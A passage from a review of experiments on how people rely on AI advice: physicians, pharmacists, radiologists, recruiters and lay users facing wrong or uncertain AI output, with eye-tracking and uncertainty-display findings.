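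Sources can help users notice errors that a consistent explanation hides. In the main experiment, adding links to a bare wrong answer lowered agreement from 78.2% to 68.2%, while adding them to a bare right answer raised it from 67.2% to 73.4%. But when the wrong answer came with both links and an explanation, agreement was 76.9%, almost as high as for the bare wrong answer.

Links to sources help only users who open them, and 189 of the 308 participants never did, although the links were real, relevant and mostly accurate. When Theta was wrong, participants who opened at least one source answered correctly in 37.0% of cases, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but ignored them. Participants chose whether to click, so part of this gap may be because those who clicked were already more careful. Even those who clicked answered wrongly in most cases. They may have missed the relevant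 passage or failed to see that it conflicted with Theta's answer. Outside the laboratory, links may also be broken or irrelevant, or lead to pages that repeat the error.

### Learning from outcomes

Feedback seems the most dependable way for users to learn that advice is wrong, because they can wait for the outcome instead of judging the advice themselves. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether physicians learn from outcomes that contradict an AI system in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*.

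The researchers recruited physicians through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. The first experiment had 105 physicians with an average of 13 years of professional experience, and the second had 118 with an average of 11. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI system had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the physician chose whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. The labels did not predict recovery in either experiment. In the first, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, 70% recovered either way, so the drug did nothing. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The correct rating was the difference between the recovery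 rates with and without the drug.

| | Experiment 1: "highly sensitive" | Experiment 1: "lowly sensitive" | Experiment 2: "highly sensitive" | Experiment 2: "lowly sensitive" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients given the drug | 89% | 56% | 78% | 37% |
| Average effectiveness rating | 69.5 | 51.0 | 67.6 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

The physicians followed the labels in both experiments, and after 60 outcomes they still believed that the drug worked better for the "highly sensitive" group. They also believed that a useless drug had a substantial effect. After the first experiment, they rated the AI's reliability at 3.65 out of 5 on average. Neither this rating nor their general attitude to AI predicted how often they gave the drug.

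Part of the explanation is that the physicians' own choices affected the results they saw. In the first experiment, they treated about 27 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients and 17 of the 30 "lowly sensitive" ones. Given the true recovery rates, about 19 patients in the first group and 14 in the second would recover. A physician who counted recoveries by label would conclude that the AI was right, but the difference arose only because physicians who believed the label had treated more of the first group. To see the error, a physician had to compare recovery rates among treated patients only, which were about 70% in both groups.

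That explanation does not cover the second experiment, in which about 21 of 30 patients in each group recovered regardless of treatment, so a count by label would have shown no difference. The physicians may instead have remembered the patients who took the drug and got better, about 16 of the "highly sensitive" and 8 of the "lowly sensitive". Consistent with this, physicians who gave the drug to more "lowly sensitive" patients also rated it as more effective for them (r = 0.57), though a correlation cannot establish the cause.

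The evidence against the labels in the first experiment was weaker than it looks. With 27 treated patients in one group and 17 in the other, recovery rates would often differ by 14 percentage points or more by chance alone. A physician who began by trusting the label could not have ruled out a real difference as large as the ratings imply. Chance less easily explains why physicians gave a drug that did nothing an average rating of 67.6. But that figure is close to 70%, the share of treated patients who recovered, and some physicians may have been reporting this share instead of the drug's added benefit.

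Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that the physicians may have been deferring sensibly to their only expert source. The physicians knew nothing about the disease, and nobody had told them whether the system was validated or experimental. The task also left out the patient histories that physicians normally use, and the researchers relied on participants' own statements that they were doctors. An earlier study by the same team found the same pattern in lay people. Neither of the new experiments included labels from a human colleague, so the results don't show that physicians are especially credulous about AI.

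Even so, these conditions made wrong advice easier to notice in one respect, because every decision produced an outcome within seconds. In screening, a biopsy result may take weeks, and if a woman with cancer is not recalled, the radiologist may never learn of the miss.

### Do bad systems expose themselves?

One might expect users to find out for themselves that a system is bad and to stop following it. This requires them to perceive the system as unreliable, which is a different matter from its being unreliable. Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, capture the difference in a simple model. Let *pᵢ* be a user's chance of being right on her own, *pₐ* the AI's actual accuracy and *pₑ* the accuracy she expects of it. If nobody tells her *pₐ*, she follows the AI whenever *pₑ* is greater than *pᵢ*, but her chance of being right is then *pₐ*. She therefore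 loses by following it when

*pₐ* < *pᵢ* < *pₑ*

A user who would be right 35% of the time alone loses 15 percentage points of accuracy if she follows an AI that she expects to be 60% accurate but that is only 20% accurate.

To test this, the researchers used transcripts of a 1950s American game show in which three contestants claimed to be the same person and two were lying. The 545 participants each read five transcripts and guessed who was telling the truth. They then saw an AI's guess for each transcript and could switch to it. The AI was right on one, two or three of the five. Only half of the participants learned its accuracy before deciding whether to switch.

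| AI's accuracy | Switched to the AI's guess: accuracy hidden | Switched: accuracy disclosed | Change in participants' accuracy: hidden | Change: disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22% | 14% | −5 points | +0.4 points |
| 40% | 24% | 17% | −2 points | +2 points |
| 60% | 25% | 23% | about +10 points | about +10 points |

When the AI's accuracy was hidden, participants switched about equally often whether it was accurate or inaccurate. On average, they expected each of the three versions to be right on three out of five transcripts. The worst version, which did worse than random guessing, significantly lowered participants' accuracy below what it was without advice, to about 26%. Showing participants the AI's accuracy prevented this loss. The changes for the version that was right 40% of the time were not significant.

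Participants had no feedback while they were deciding, so they could see that the AI's guess was wrong only if they had worked out the answer themselves. The transcripts that the AI got wrong were also hard for people. Participants' own guesses were right about 28% of the time on the five transcripts that made up the worst adviser's record, compared with 41% and 37% on the other two sets. The results do depend somewhat on the procedure, because asking participants in advance how accurate they expected the AI to be changed how often they switched.

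*When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) adds the feedback that was missing by telling participants after each decision whether it was correct. In the experiment, 330 lay participants judged ten skin lesions, ten loan applications and ten hotel reviews. They could decide each case themselves or delegate it to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones about 15%. Depending on the group, three, six or nine of the ten systems were bad. Each round had a new set of ten systems, but the share of bad ones stayed the same.

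The researchers assumed, from earlier studies, that people would get about 55% of such cases right alone. A system picked at random would be right 67.5% of the time with three bad systems in ten, 45% with six and 22.5% with nine. Participants without further information should therefore have delegated every decision when three systems were bad and none when six or nine were. In the groups that saw either no information about the systems or only a test-accuracy score, participants delegated 60% of decisions with three bad systems, 48% with six and 33% with nine. They responded to bad results, but much too weakly. Their estimates of how many systems were bad hardly improved over the 30 rounds. They guessed too high when bad systems were rare and too low when they were common.

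Showing each system's test accuracy did not change how often participants delegated, but it helped them choose between systems. All good systems scored high, as did a third of the bad ones, so a low score always identified a bad system. Participants who saw the scores got about 1.2 more cases right out of ten when three systems were bad, and 0.8 more when six were. With nine bad systems, the gain was small and not significant. Only one in four high-scoring systems in that market was good, so a high score was a less reliable sign of a good system than in markets with fewer bad ones.

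Another 30 participants faced nine bad systems and one good one, but also saw the quality of each system's training data, which let them identify the good one with certainty. They almost never chose a bad system. But they delegated only 57.7% of their decisions, although the good system was right 90% of the time. Erlei and colleagues suggest that overconfidence, a wish to stay in control and lingering distrust may explain this.

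The claim that users will notice bad systems is therefore only partly true. People react to poor results, but they can need far more than 30 cases to tell a mostly good set of systems from a mostly bad one. Learning was harder for the participants than for a radiologist who uses one product for years, because the set of systems kept changing. But unlike her, they were told the correct answer after every decision.

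Users can know that a system is bad without knowing which of its answers are wrong. Participants who learned that the game-show AI was only 20% accurate did no worse with its advice than they had done alone, but they did no better either.

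## Where users look

Researchers can track a user's eyes to find out whether she returns to the evidence before she accepts or rejects advice. Her decision alone doesn't show this, because a pharmacist who approves the wrong pills may have compared them with the right ones and missed the difference, or may not have looked at them at all.

### What eye movements measure

When people examine an image, their eyes rest on one spot for a fraction of a second and then jump to the next. Each rest is called a fixation, and people take in fine detail mainly during fixations. Researchers divide the screen into regions, such as the X-ray and the AI's advice, and use a camera to estimate which region each fixation falls on. Dwell time is the total duration of fixations on a region. Gaze switching is the number of times the eyes move between two regions, such as the advice and the X-ray.

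Dwell time on a region can rise because the user makes more fixations or because each one lasts longer. It can also rise while the region's share of the viewing time stays the same. If a radiologist looks at one X-ray for 4 of 8 seconds of viewing time and at another for 5 of 10, her dwell time is longer on the second, but the share is half both times.

A user who looks longer may be checking the advice, confused by the display, or working harder because the image is faint. Han, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking*, warn that frequent gaze switching can also reflect uncertainty, a difficult task or a demanding interface. It helps to know what the user looked at and whether she would have looked at the same image for as long without the advice.

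### Pharmacists checking pills

Pharmacists check that the pills in a bottle match the prescription before they hand it over. *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists* (Tsai, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports an online experiment based on this check. Thirty licensed American pharmacists compared a photograph of the pills in each bottle with a reference photograph of the correct drug, then accepted or rejected the bottle. The correct drug was in 76% of the bottles. Each pharmacist made 100 checks without AI and 100 with it, and the order of the two sets was random. A webcam recorded their eye movements.

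The AI was a neural network that identified the pills from the photograph. Half of the pharmacists saw its advice as a "match plot", which compared the imprint, colour, shape and score line of the identified drug with those of the prescribed one and gave each a green tick or a red cross. The other half saw the match plot and a histogram of 50 predictions for the same photograph, which the researchers generated by dropout. When the predictions agreed, the histogram had a green peak. A flat, multicoloured histogram meant low confidence.

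The network was normally right about 98.5% of the time, so 100 checks would have included only one or two errors. The researchers therefore added more of the cases it got wrong, which lowered the accuracy of the advice to 79%.

The table shows where the pharmacists looked first and last, as a share of checks.

| | No AI | Match plot only | Match plot and histogram |
|---|---|---|---|
| First look: reference photograph | 74.4% | 45.6% | 33.7% |
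| First look: pills in the bottle | 25.6% | 12.7% | 19.4% |
| First look: match plot | – | 41.7% | 41.8% |
| First look: histogram | – | – | 5.1% |
| Last look: reference photograph | 33.6% | 20.2% | 10.5% |
| Last look: pills in the bottle | 66.4% | 47.7% | 24.4% |
| Last look: match plot | – | 32.1% | 14.5% |
| Last look: histogram | – | – | 50.6% |

Without AI, pharmacists usually started with the reference photograph and finished with the pills. With AI, they started with the match plot in about 42% of checks. Those who had the histogram rarely looked at it first, but they looked at it last in 704 of 1,391 checks. The order of looks is consistent with two explanations. They may have formed a view of the pills and then used the histogram to decide how much weight to give the advice, or they may have wanted reassurance about a decision they had already made.

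Dwell times show how long they examined the two photographs.

| | Median dwell on the pills | Median dwell on the reference photograph |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.80 s | 0.44 s |
| Match plot only | 0.80 s | 0.42 s |
| Match plot and histogram | 0.92 s | 0.43 s |
| AI advice right | 0.81 s | 0.41 s |
| AI advice wrong | 1.30 s | 0.54 s |

Pharmacists looked at the pills about 60% longer when the advice was wrong than when it was right, and they also spent longer on the reference photograph. The histogram was associated with about 15% more time on the pills and no significant difference in time on the reference photograph.

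The AI displays took up 19% to 26% of all fixations, but they did not seem to draw pharmacists' attention away from the pills. Pharmacists made an average of 4.4 fixations on the pills without AI, 4.3 with the match plot and 5.1 with the histogram.

Tsai and colleagues suggest that the histogram confused pharmacists or made them second-guess the AI, so they looked back at the pills. They also suggest that the shorter dwell times with the match plot alone may reflect over-reliance. This is hard to reconcile with the median time pharmacists spent looking at the pills, which was the same with the match plot as with no advice. Confusion does not obviously explain the histogram result either, since the researchers report that pharmacists generally decided faster with the histogram.

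This trial is unusual in varying both the display of uncertainty and the correctness of the advice, but both comparisons have limits. The histogram appeared whether or not the network was confident, so the extra 0.12 seconds is the effect of having the display and doesn't show whether pharmacists looked longer at the pills when the network was uncertain. The wrong advice came from the network's own errors, and pills that a network misidentifies may also be hard for people to identify. The researchers used different drugs for the checks without AI, so the trial doesn't show how long pharmacists would have looked at the same pills unaided.

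The statistical tests also make the histogram result look more certain than it is. The researchers compared 1,391 checks with 1,365 as if each were independent, but only 15 pharmacists were in each group. Someone who tends to look for a long time will do so on most of her checks. A standard formula shows how much this can matter:

effective number of checks = *n* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*)

Here *n* is the total number of checks, *m* is the number per person and *ρ* is the share of the variation that comes from differences between people. If *ρ* is 0.2, 1,391 checks at about 93 per person give an effective number of only about 72. A few slow lookers in the histogram group could then produce a difference of 0.12 seconds. The comparison of right and wrong advice is less affected because every pharmacist received both. The difference there is also four times as large.

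The researchers also excluded extreme dwell times to remove eye-tracking errors. This may also have excluded some of the most thorough checks.

### Radiologists reading mammograms

In the British mammography experiment by Taib and colleagues, ten readers with a median of 14 years' experience read 60 mammograms, first alone and later with AI. The system marked any region it scored 10 or more out of 100. The set contained an unusually large number of AI errors. The system missed 14 of the 40 cancers and wrongly marked 14 of the 20 healthy cases.

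| AI output | Mammograms | Readers' median accuracy, alone and with AI | Change in eye movements with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed a cancer | 14 | 71%, then 39% | Fixations per second fell from 0.47 to 0.44 (p = 0.03) |
| Marked something harmless | 14 | 21%, then 39% | Average fixation shortened from 0.56 to 0.54 s (p < 0.01) |

The readers' fixations did not change when the AI was right. AuntMinnie attributes the shorter fixations to the missed cancers, but the researchers link them to the false marks, both in their abstract and in their comments in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026).

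Taib and colleagues conclude that readers overlooked cancers the AI failed to mark because they searched less. The fixation rate did fall, which fits this explanation, but only from 0.47 to 0.44 per second, or from about 12 fixations to 11 over 25 seconds. Losing that one fixation would matter a great deal if it would have landed on the tumour, but an average rate does not show where it would have fallen.

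A reader can also miss a cancer that she has looked at. Her eyes may pass over it too quickly for her to recognise it, or she may examine it and decide that it is harmless. The absence of an AI mark could easily sway that decision without changing how she searches. Accuracy fell by almost half but the fixation rate fell by only 6%, so changed judgement probably explains at least some of the missed cancers.

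Taib and colleagues describe "a quicker, more superficial review" of the false marks, but the average fixation was only 0.02 seconds shorter, and readers made fewer mistakes on these mammograms than they had alone. They may have glanced at a mark, recognised something harmless and moved on. Median total reading time rose from 25 seconds with no marks to 34 seconds with four or more.

The readers always used the AI in the second round, so they may have remembered some images or read faster. Their fixations did not change on mammograms where the AI was right, which is evidence against this explanation, because familiarity should have affected those too. The readers also had little experience with AI, and people who use it every day may search differently.

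Gommers, Verboom and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, tracked the eye movements of twelve radiologists as they read 150 mammograms, half of them with cancer, both alone and with a commercial AI system. With the system, the chance that a reader rated a random cancer as more suspicious than a random healthy case (the area under the curve) rose from 0.93 to 0.97.

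With the AI, the radiologists fixated on less of the breast (9.5% of its area, down from 11.1%) but spent longer looking at the cancers (5.4 seconds, up from 4.4). Reading time did not change significantly. Gommers says in RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* (2025) that low scores probably reassured the radiologists, while high scores prompted a second look.

Concentrating on the marked areas saves effort when the marks are right. When the system misses a cancer, the same habit can draw the reader's eyes away from it, which may be part of what happened in the British experiment. AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo* reports that Gommers and colleagues recognised this risk. But their gaze figures are averages across cases with right and wrong advice, so they cannot show how search changed when the system was wrong.

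AI marks do not always narrow the search. *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, a pilot study of chest X-rays, found that radiologists spotted abnormalities sooner when the software marked them, but spent longer on each image and looked at more of the lungs.

### Sending users back to the evidence

Han and colleagues tested whether an explanation can get users to look at the image again. They asked 56 people with clinical training, nearly half of them medical students, whether 24 chest X-rays showed fluid around the lungs. The researchers prepared the AI advice themselves and made it wrong for six of the X-rays. Half the participants could open a card that named a region to inspect and a sign to look for, such as a blunted angle at the base of the lung. The card gave no diagnosis or confidence score.

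When the advice was wrong, participants who could open the card switched between the advice and the X-ray 8.52 times on average, compared with 6.04 times for those without it. They also looked at the X-ray for longer (5.12 seconds versus 4.26), although the X-ray's share of their total time did not change. Both groups saw the same images with the same advice, so the difficulty of the images cannot explain the difference. Some of the extra looking may have come from participants following the card's directions without suspecting an error. Participants with the card rejected the wrong advice slightly more often (56.5% versus 51.2%), but Han and colleagues do not claim that the card improved accuracy.

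Even without the card, participants looked at the X-ray longer when the advice was wrong. The researchers estimated from their model that dwell time was about 24% lower when the advice was right. But the wrong advice always accompanied the same six X-rays, which may have been harder to read. The researchers adjusted for difficulty using a rough rating, which can only partly correct for this.

An explanation can also draw attention away from the evidence. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), adding explanations raised the median share of fixation time on the AI advice area from 18.8% to 23.7%, and participants looked less at the shift plan. The study suggests that the explanations reduced the need to check the plan by eye. That saves work if the advice is right, but errors may go unnoticed. The card in the X-ray experiment pointed users to the image, whereas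 the scheduling explanations sat beside the advice and gave users more to read there. This might explain the opposite results, though the tasks also differ in most other ways.

In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) asked 38 physicians to choose drug and fluid doses for six patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The physicians worked in a simulated intensive-care ward with a mannequin as the patient, a vital-signs monitor, a paper chart and a screen for AI advice. They assessed each patient and chose doses before seeing the AI's recommendation, and could then revise their choice. Two of the six recommendations each physician received were unsafe.

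The 19 physicians for whom eye tracking worked made an average of 960 fixations on the AI screen after an unsafe recommendation appeared, 37% more than the 700 they made after a safe one. They did not look significantly more at the chart, the monitor or the patient. Festor and colleagues see no outward sign that the physicians were trying to work out why the advice was unsafe. But the physicians had just examined the patient and settled on a dose, so they could compare the recommendation with their own answer from memory. Most of them stopped the unsafe recommendations.

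Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) analysed the same 19 physicians in more detail in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*. The extra fixations fell almost entirely on the recommendation, not on the four explanations next to it. The number of fixations was not clearly related to how far physicians moved their doses towards the advice. With so few participants, the study could have missed real effects of either kind.

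The physicians blinked 23.7 times a minute while looking at the AI displays, compared with 12.0 times for the chart, monitor and patient. People tend to blink less when they concentrate, so the physicians may have looked at the AI screen often without reading it closely.

### Attention without eye movements

People can attend to something without looking straight at it. To measure such attention, Peters and colleagues taught students to sort coloured shapes into two types, A and B. In the main experiment, with 49 usable participants, two shapes appeared, one on each side of a letter. The letter classified both shapes, and the students were asked to imagine that it came from an AI. It could be right for both shapes, for one or for neither. The shapes then flickered, at the same moment or up to a tenth of a second apart. The students said which had flickered first, then judged whether the letter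 was correct for each shape.

The researchers used a model in which the two shapes compete for a limited capacity, *C*, measured in flickers processed per second. One shape receives a share *w* of this capacity and the other receives the rest. If the first shape flickers *t* seconds before the other, the probability that the participant names it as the first is

P = 1 − (1 − *w*) × e^(−*C* × *w* × *t*)

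When the shapes flicker together, *t* is 0 and the probability equals *w*. A participant who then names one shape more often than the other is giving it more attention. A higher *C* means she judges the order more accurately.

Capacity was about 112 flickers per second when both classifications were right and 106 when both were wrong. This difference is tiny in practice. If one shape flickers a sixtieth of a second before the other and attention is evenly split, the model predicts correct answers in 80.3% of cases at the higher capacity and 79.3% at the lower. The evidence for the difference is also weak, since the data made a drop of more than 5 flickers per second only about 1.5 times as likely as a smaller drop or none.

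When one shape was classified wrongly and the other correctly, each received half of the attention (*w* = 0.50). Wrong classifications may therefore have slowed processing slightly without drawing attention to the misclassified shape. The drop in a participant's capacity was unrelated to how well they judged the classifications (r = 0.04).

Participants attended more to shapes that were easy to sort, perhaps because they had little time to answer. Sorting abstract shapes with imaginary AI advice is very different from reading a mammogram, but the result is a reason to be careful with experiments in which wrong advice always accompanies particular images.

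### Why wrong advice lengthened some looks and shortened others

Pharmacists looked at the pills for longer when the advice was wrong, while mammogram readers made slightly shorter fixations on images with false marks. The dwell times in the pharmacist trial are totals for a whole check, whereas the mammography figures are averages for a single fixation. The results do not necessarily conflict, because a reader can make shorter fixations and still look longer overall.

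The studies also made different comparisons. Tsai and colleagues compared wrong advice with right advice on different pills, so the pharmacists could have looked longer because the pills with wrong advice were more difficult, even if the advice itself had no effect. Taib and colleagues compared reading with and without AI on the same mammograms, so the difficulty of the mammograms cannot explain the readers' shorter fixations.

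The reference photograph could explain why wrong advice lengthens inspection in one task and not in the other, if that difference is real. Neither experiment varied whether users had a reference, so this is only a hypothesis. Suppose the match plot shows a red cross for the imprint, but the imprints in the two photographs look the same. The pharmacist can see the conflict and compare the photographs again until she is sure. When an AI system leaves a cancer unmarked, the mammogram reader has no picture of the correct answer to compare with the image, so she has no sign that she should look again unless she spots the tumour herself.

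One result in the pharmacist trial fits this explanation. When the advice was wrong, pharmacists looked longer at both the reference photograph and the pills, as they would if they were comparing the two. But they might also have looked longer because the pills were hard to read.

The other experiments suggest that a reference is neither necessary nor sufficient to make users look longer. Participants in the X-ray experiment had no reference image and still looked longer when the advice was wrong, although the six X-rays used may explain this. The intensive-care physicians had plenty of evidence around them but did not go back to it. Users may look longer when they notice a conflict between the advice and something they can see or already know, and need another look to resolve it. A radiologist who immediately recognises a falsely marked calcification has no reason to keep looking, so a visible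 error can also shorten an inspection.

The type of error could also matter. Pharmacists could always check four claims in the match plot, but readers have no mark to examine when the AI misses a cancer. This could explain why readers searched less in those cases. It does not explain their shorter fixations on falsely marked mammograms, which had a specific mark to check.

Researchers could test the reference hypothesis by showing pharmacists the same pills, with right advice for some and wrong advice for others, and replacing the reference photograph with a written description in half of the checks. If the hypothesis is correct, wrong advice should increase the time pharmacists spend inspecting the pills much more when they have the photograph than when they have the description. Researchers could run a similar test in mammography by providing or withholding the earlier images that helped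 the Norwegian radiologists dismiss false marks. They would need to record total dwell time on each marked region as well as the length of single fixations, so they could compare the results with the pharmacists'.

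## Whether users think harder and check

Eye tracking can show that a pharmacist looked at the pills for longer, but not what she did with the extra time. She may have slowed down, looked for more evidence or reasoned better, and each of these can happen without the others. Researchers often describe any of these changes as more careful use of AI.

In the earlier example, a nurse typed a child's weight as 21 kg instead of 12 kg. The system might also mark the dose as uncertain. A pharmacist who then reads the recommendation three times has slowed down. If she phones the ward to ask for the child's weight, she has looked for evidence. If she realises that 21 kg is far too heavy for a two-year-old, she has reasoned better, though this may take her only five seconds.

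Researchers can time decisions and count the sources people open, but reasoning is harder to observe. To assess it, they can grade the reasons people write down or test whether people have become better at telling right advice from wrong.

When AI advice admits doubt, the user has a reason to pause. The admission may also point her to the part of the advice that needs evidence, or suggest a specific mistake to look for. But reading and interpreting it takes attention away from the case. She may even treat it as a reason to stop checking, for example if she thinks "90% certain" means that someone has already checked.

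### Doubt about words, reasoning steps and whole answers

In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) tested whether it matters which part of an answer the doubt applies to. They gave 192 American adults, most of them graduates and none with a medical job, eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Each question came with an answer that a language model had written in advance, and half of the answers were wrong. Participants could open links in the answer or search the web before deciding.

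One group saw no sign of uncertainty, and another saw a bar showing the uncertainty of the whole answer. A third saw a diagram that split the answer into a main claim and the arguments for and against it, and showed the uncertainty of each. The fourth saw the uncertain words shaded in red.

| | No doubt shown | Whole answer | Reasoning steps | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI | 67.4% | 65.7% | 66.9% | 73.0% |
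| Agreed when the AI was right | 82.7% | 76.6% | 82.0% | 88.6% |
| Agreed when the AI was wrong | 51.7% | 55.1% | 51.9% | 57.3% |
| Confidence in own answer (1–5) | 4.25 | 4.09 | 3.96 | 4.16 |
| Answered correctly | 65.7% | 61.7% | 64.6% | 64.8% |

Shading the uncertain words significantly increased agreement with the AI, by about six percentage points whether the AI was right or wrong. Participants accepted more of the AI's answers without getting better at telling right ones from wrong ones. The gains and losses in accuracy cancelled out because half of the answers were wrong. If the AI had been right nine times in ten, the same increase in agreement would have raised accuracy by nearly five percentage points with no improvement in reasoning.

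Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the shading reassured people, perhaps because a few red words made the rest of the answer look reliable. The shading was also a poor guide to truth, because it reflected the probability of each word, not the probability that the claim was true.

The diagram of reasoning steps made participants less confident in their own answers, and they also checked less. They opened links on 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% when no doubt was shown, and searched the web on 24.7%, compared with 34.2%. The researchers think participants used the diagram as a substitute for outside evidence. But the diagram also added arguments for and against the answer, and these may have satisfied people more than the uncertainty figures did. One participant who saw the diagram didn't check because the AI seemed to have summarised all the key information.

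Checking less can be reasonable if people skip searches they don't need, and the diagram may have helped participants do that. Those who saw it searched on 33.9% of the questions that the AI got wrong and 15.7% of those it got right. Participants who saw no display of doubt searched about as often whether the AI was right or wrong.

None of the displays significantly changed accuracy or the time people took. Participants were probably limited in part by their ability to use what they found. One reported carefully verifying answers by web search and being very confident, but got only half of the questions right, no better than guessing.

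### Helping users choose what to check

Users who cannot check all of a long answer have to choose which parts to check. Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) built U-Lens, a tool that marks doubtful words, sentences and connections between statements in a chatbot's answer. It ranks the marks, explains what might be wrong with each and suggests how to check it.

Eighteen participants aged 18 to 26 used U-Lens on one text and a simpler display on another. The simpler display labelled each sentence's support as low, medium or high. Participants had to imagine they were preparing each text for a teammate, and they could make only five checks.

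| | Sentence labels | U-Lens |
|---|---|---|
| Total time | 28.8 min | 22.3 min |
| Checks spent on statements without errors, out of five | 1.75 | 0.13 |
| Mental demand (1–7) | 5.56 | 3.94 |
| Correct judgements about the checked statements | 62.5% | 72.5% |
| Quality of written reasons (0–5) | 4.08 | 4.29 |

The differences in time, wasted checks and mental demand were statistically significant, but those in accuracy and quality of reasons were not. With 18 participants, the study could easily have missed a real gain in accuracy. U-Lens therefore helped people look for evidence in better places and in less time. Both displays signalled doubt, so the comparison doesn't show how people would have done without that signal.

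Thirteen participants said U-Lens drew their attention to details they would otherwise have assumed were correct. But the tool can also lead users to skip everything it leaves unmarked. One participant said that if an unmarked sentence contained an error, "there is no way I would verify that sentence". Another felt obliged to do extra work to check that the tool had not missed anything. Mei and colleagues scored the checks people made but not the errors they missed, so the size of this risk is unknown. Radiologists may face it too, since in one of the eye-tracking experiments they looked at less of the breast when they had AI marks.

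### Mental models and mental effort

Both of these experiments tested lay people. *Uncertainty-Awareness in AI-Augmented Decision-Making* (Jaki, Jussupow and Benlian, 2025) instead studied 101 healthcare professionals and advanced medical students, who received AI diagnoses with no, moderate or high levels of information about uncertainty. The study examined their mental models (their understanding of what the system can do and where it fails) and their cognitive load (the mental effort the task demanded).

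Moderate and high levels of information about uncertainty each brought clinicians' mental models closer to how the system performed and improved their cognitive load. This is evidence against the worry that any such information will overload a busy clinician. A statistical analysis also linked better mental models and cognitive load to more appropriate reliance. That link is weaker evidence because the researchers varied only the information, not the mental models or cognitive load directly. Clinicians with more medical skill might both understand the system better and rely on it more appropriately, even if neither causes the other.

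Jaki and colleagues recommend moderate information. Both moderate and high information improved the two measures linked to appropriate reliance, so the case for preferring moderate information depends on how large the effects were. High information did not make the system seem more transparent, but perceived transparency did not explain appropriate reliance.

### When users know that a system is mediocre

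Users might also think harder if they know that a system is often wrong, even when it never flags doubt about a particular case. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), the best-known test of this idea, argued that a more accurate AI can lead to worse decisions because people have less reason to make an effort.

His argument starts from a simple model. A recruiter can follow the AI at no cost, or study the application herself at a cost *C* and be certain to decide correctly. If a correct decision is worth 1 to her, studying is worth 1 − *C*, and following the AI is worth the probability that it is right. She therefore studies an application only when

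probability that the AI is wrong > *C*

Suppose *C* is 0.2. With an AI that is always 75% confident and right 75% of the time, she studies every application and makes no mistakes. With one that is always 85% confident and right 85% of the time, she sensibly follows its advice, because that gives her 0.85 rather than the 0.8 she would get from studying, but she is wrong on 15% of applications. The more accurate AI therefore leads to worse decisions. This result depends on the assumption that studying an application guarantees the right decision. If studying made her right only 70% of the time, she would do better to follow either AI.

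To test the idea, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 applications each for a software job. They had to judge applicants only on their mathematical ability, which he knew from an international skills test. Some recruiters worked without AI. Each of the others had an AI that was right about 75%, about 85% or 100% of the time, and he told them how accurate theirs was. They assessed four applications without AI and then practised on eight with it, getting feedback on all 12. They got no feedback on the remaining 32.

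Recruiters with the 75% system spent longer on each application, opened more information and followed the AI less often than those with the 85% system. They were also more accurate on average, but the difference was statistically significant only on a scale that rewarded confidence in correct decisions and penalized confidence in wrong ones. It was not significant when decisions were counted simply as right or wrong. The evidence that the weaker AI made recruiters work harder is therefore stronger than the evidence that it improved their decisions.

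Popular accounts have overstated the result. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, quotes Ethan Mollick's claim in *Co-Intelligence* that recruiters with high-quality AI made worse decisions than recruiters with no AI. Dell'Acqua found that, on average, recruiters did better with either imperfect system than with none.

The advantage of the weaker system came mainly from recruiters who reported considerable experience. They did better than less experienced recruiters with the 75% system, but worse with the 85% system and the perfect one. Dell'Acqua attributes this to experienced recruiters trusting their own judgement more. That helps when the AI often needs correcting, but does harm when it doesn't.

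The experiment does not separate the effect of what recruiters were told from the effect of the errors they saw. In the eight practice applications, the 75% system would have made two errors on average and the 85% system about one, and feedback showed recruiters these errors. In the game-show experiment, participants who knew the AI's accuracy gained most from the most accurate system, so worse AI does not always lead to better decisions. However, even the most accurate system was often wrong, and the researchers did not measure effort.

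### Deciding before seeing the advice

Designers can also require users to think by asking for a decision before showing the advice. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a task that resembles passport control. Lay participants in Germany judged whether two photographs showed the same man. The advice came from a real face-recognition model, which was right on 92.5% of pairs.

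In one experiment, 86 participants judged some pairs alone and some with the AI's verdict visible from the start. For other pairs, they had to decide first and saw the verdict only if it contradicted their answer, which they could then change. The table breaks down the errors as shares of all decisions in each arrangement.

| | Verdict visible from the start | Decide first |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected a right verdict | 5.58% | 4.01% |
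| Accepted a wrong verdict | 2.12% | 0.90% |
| Made the same mistake as the AI, so saw no verdict | – | 1.92% |
| All errors | 7.70% | 6.83% |

Participants did better in both arrangements than alone, but overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the two. Deciding first did seem to help people judge contradictory advice. They kept their right answer 84% of the time when the AI wrongly contradicted them, and switched 59% of the time when the AI was right and they were wrong.

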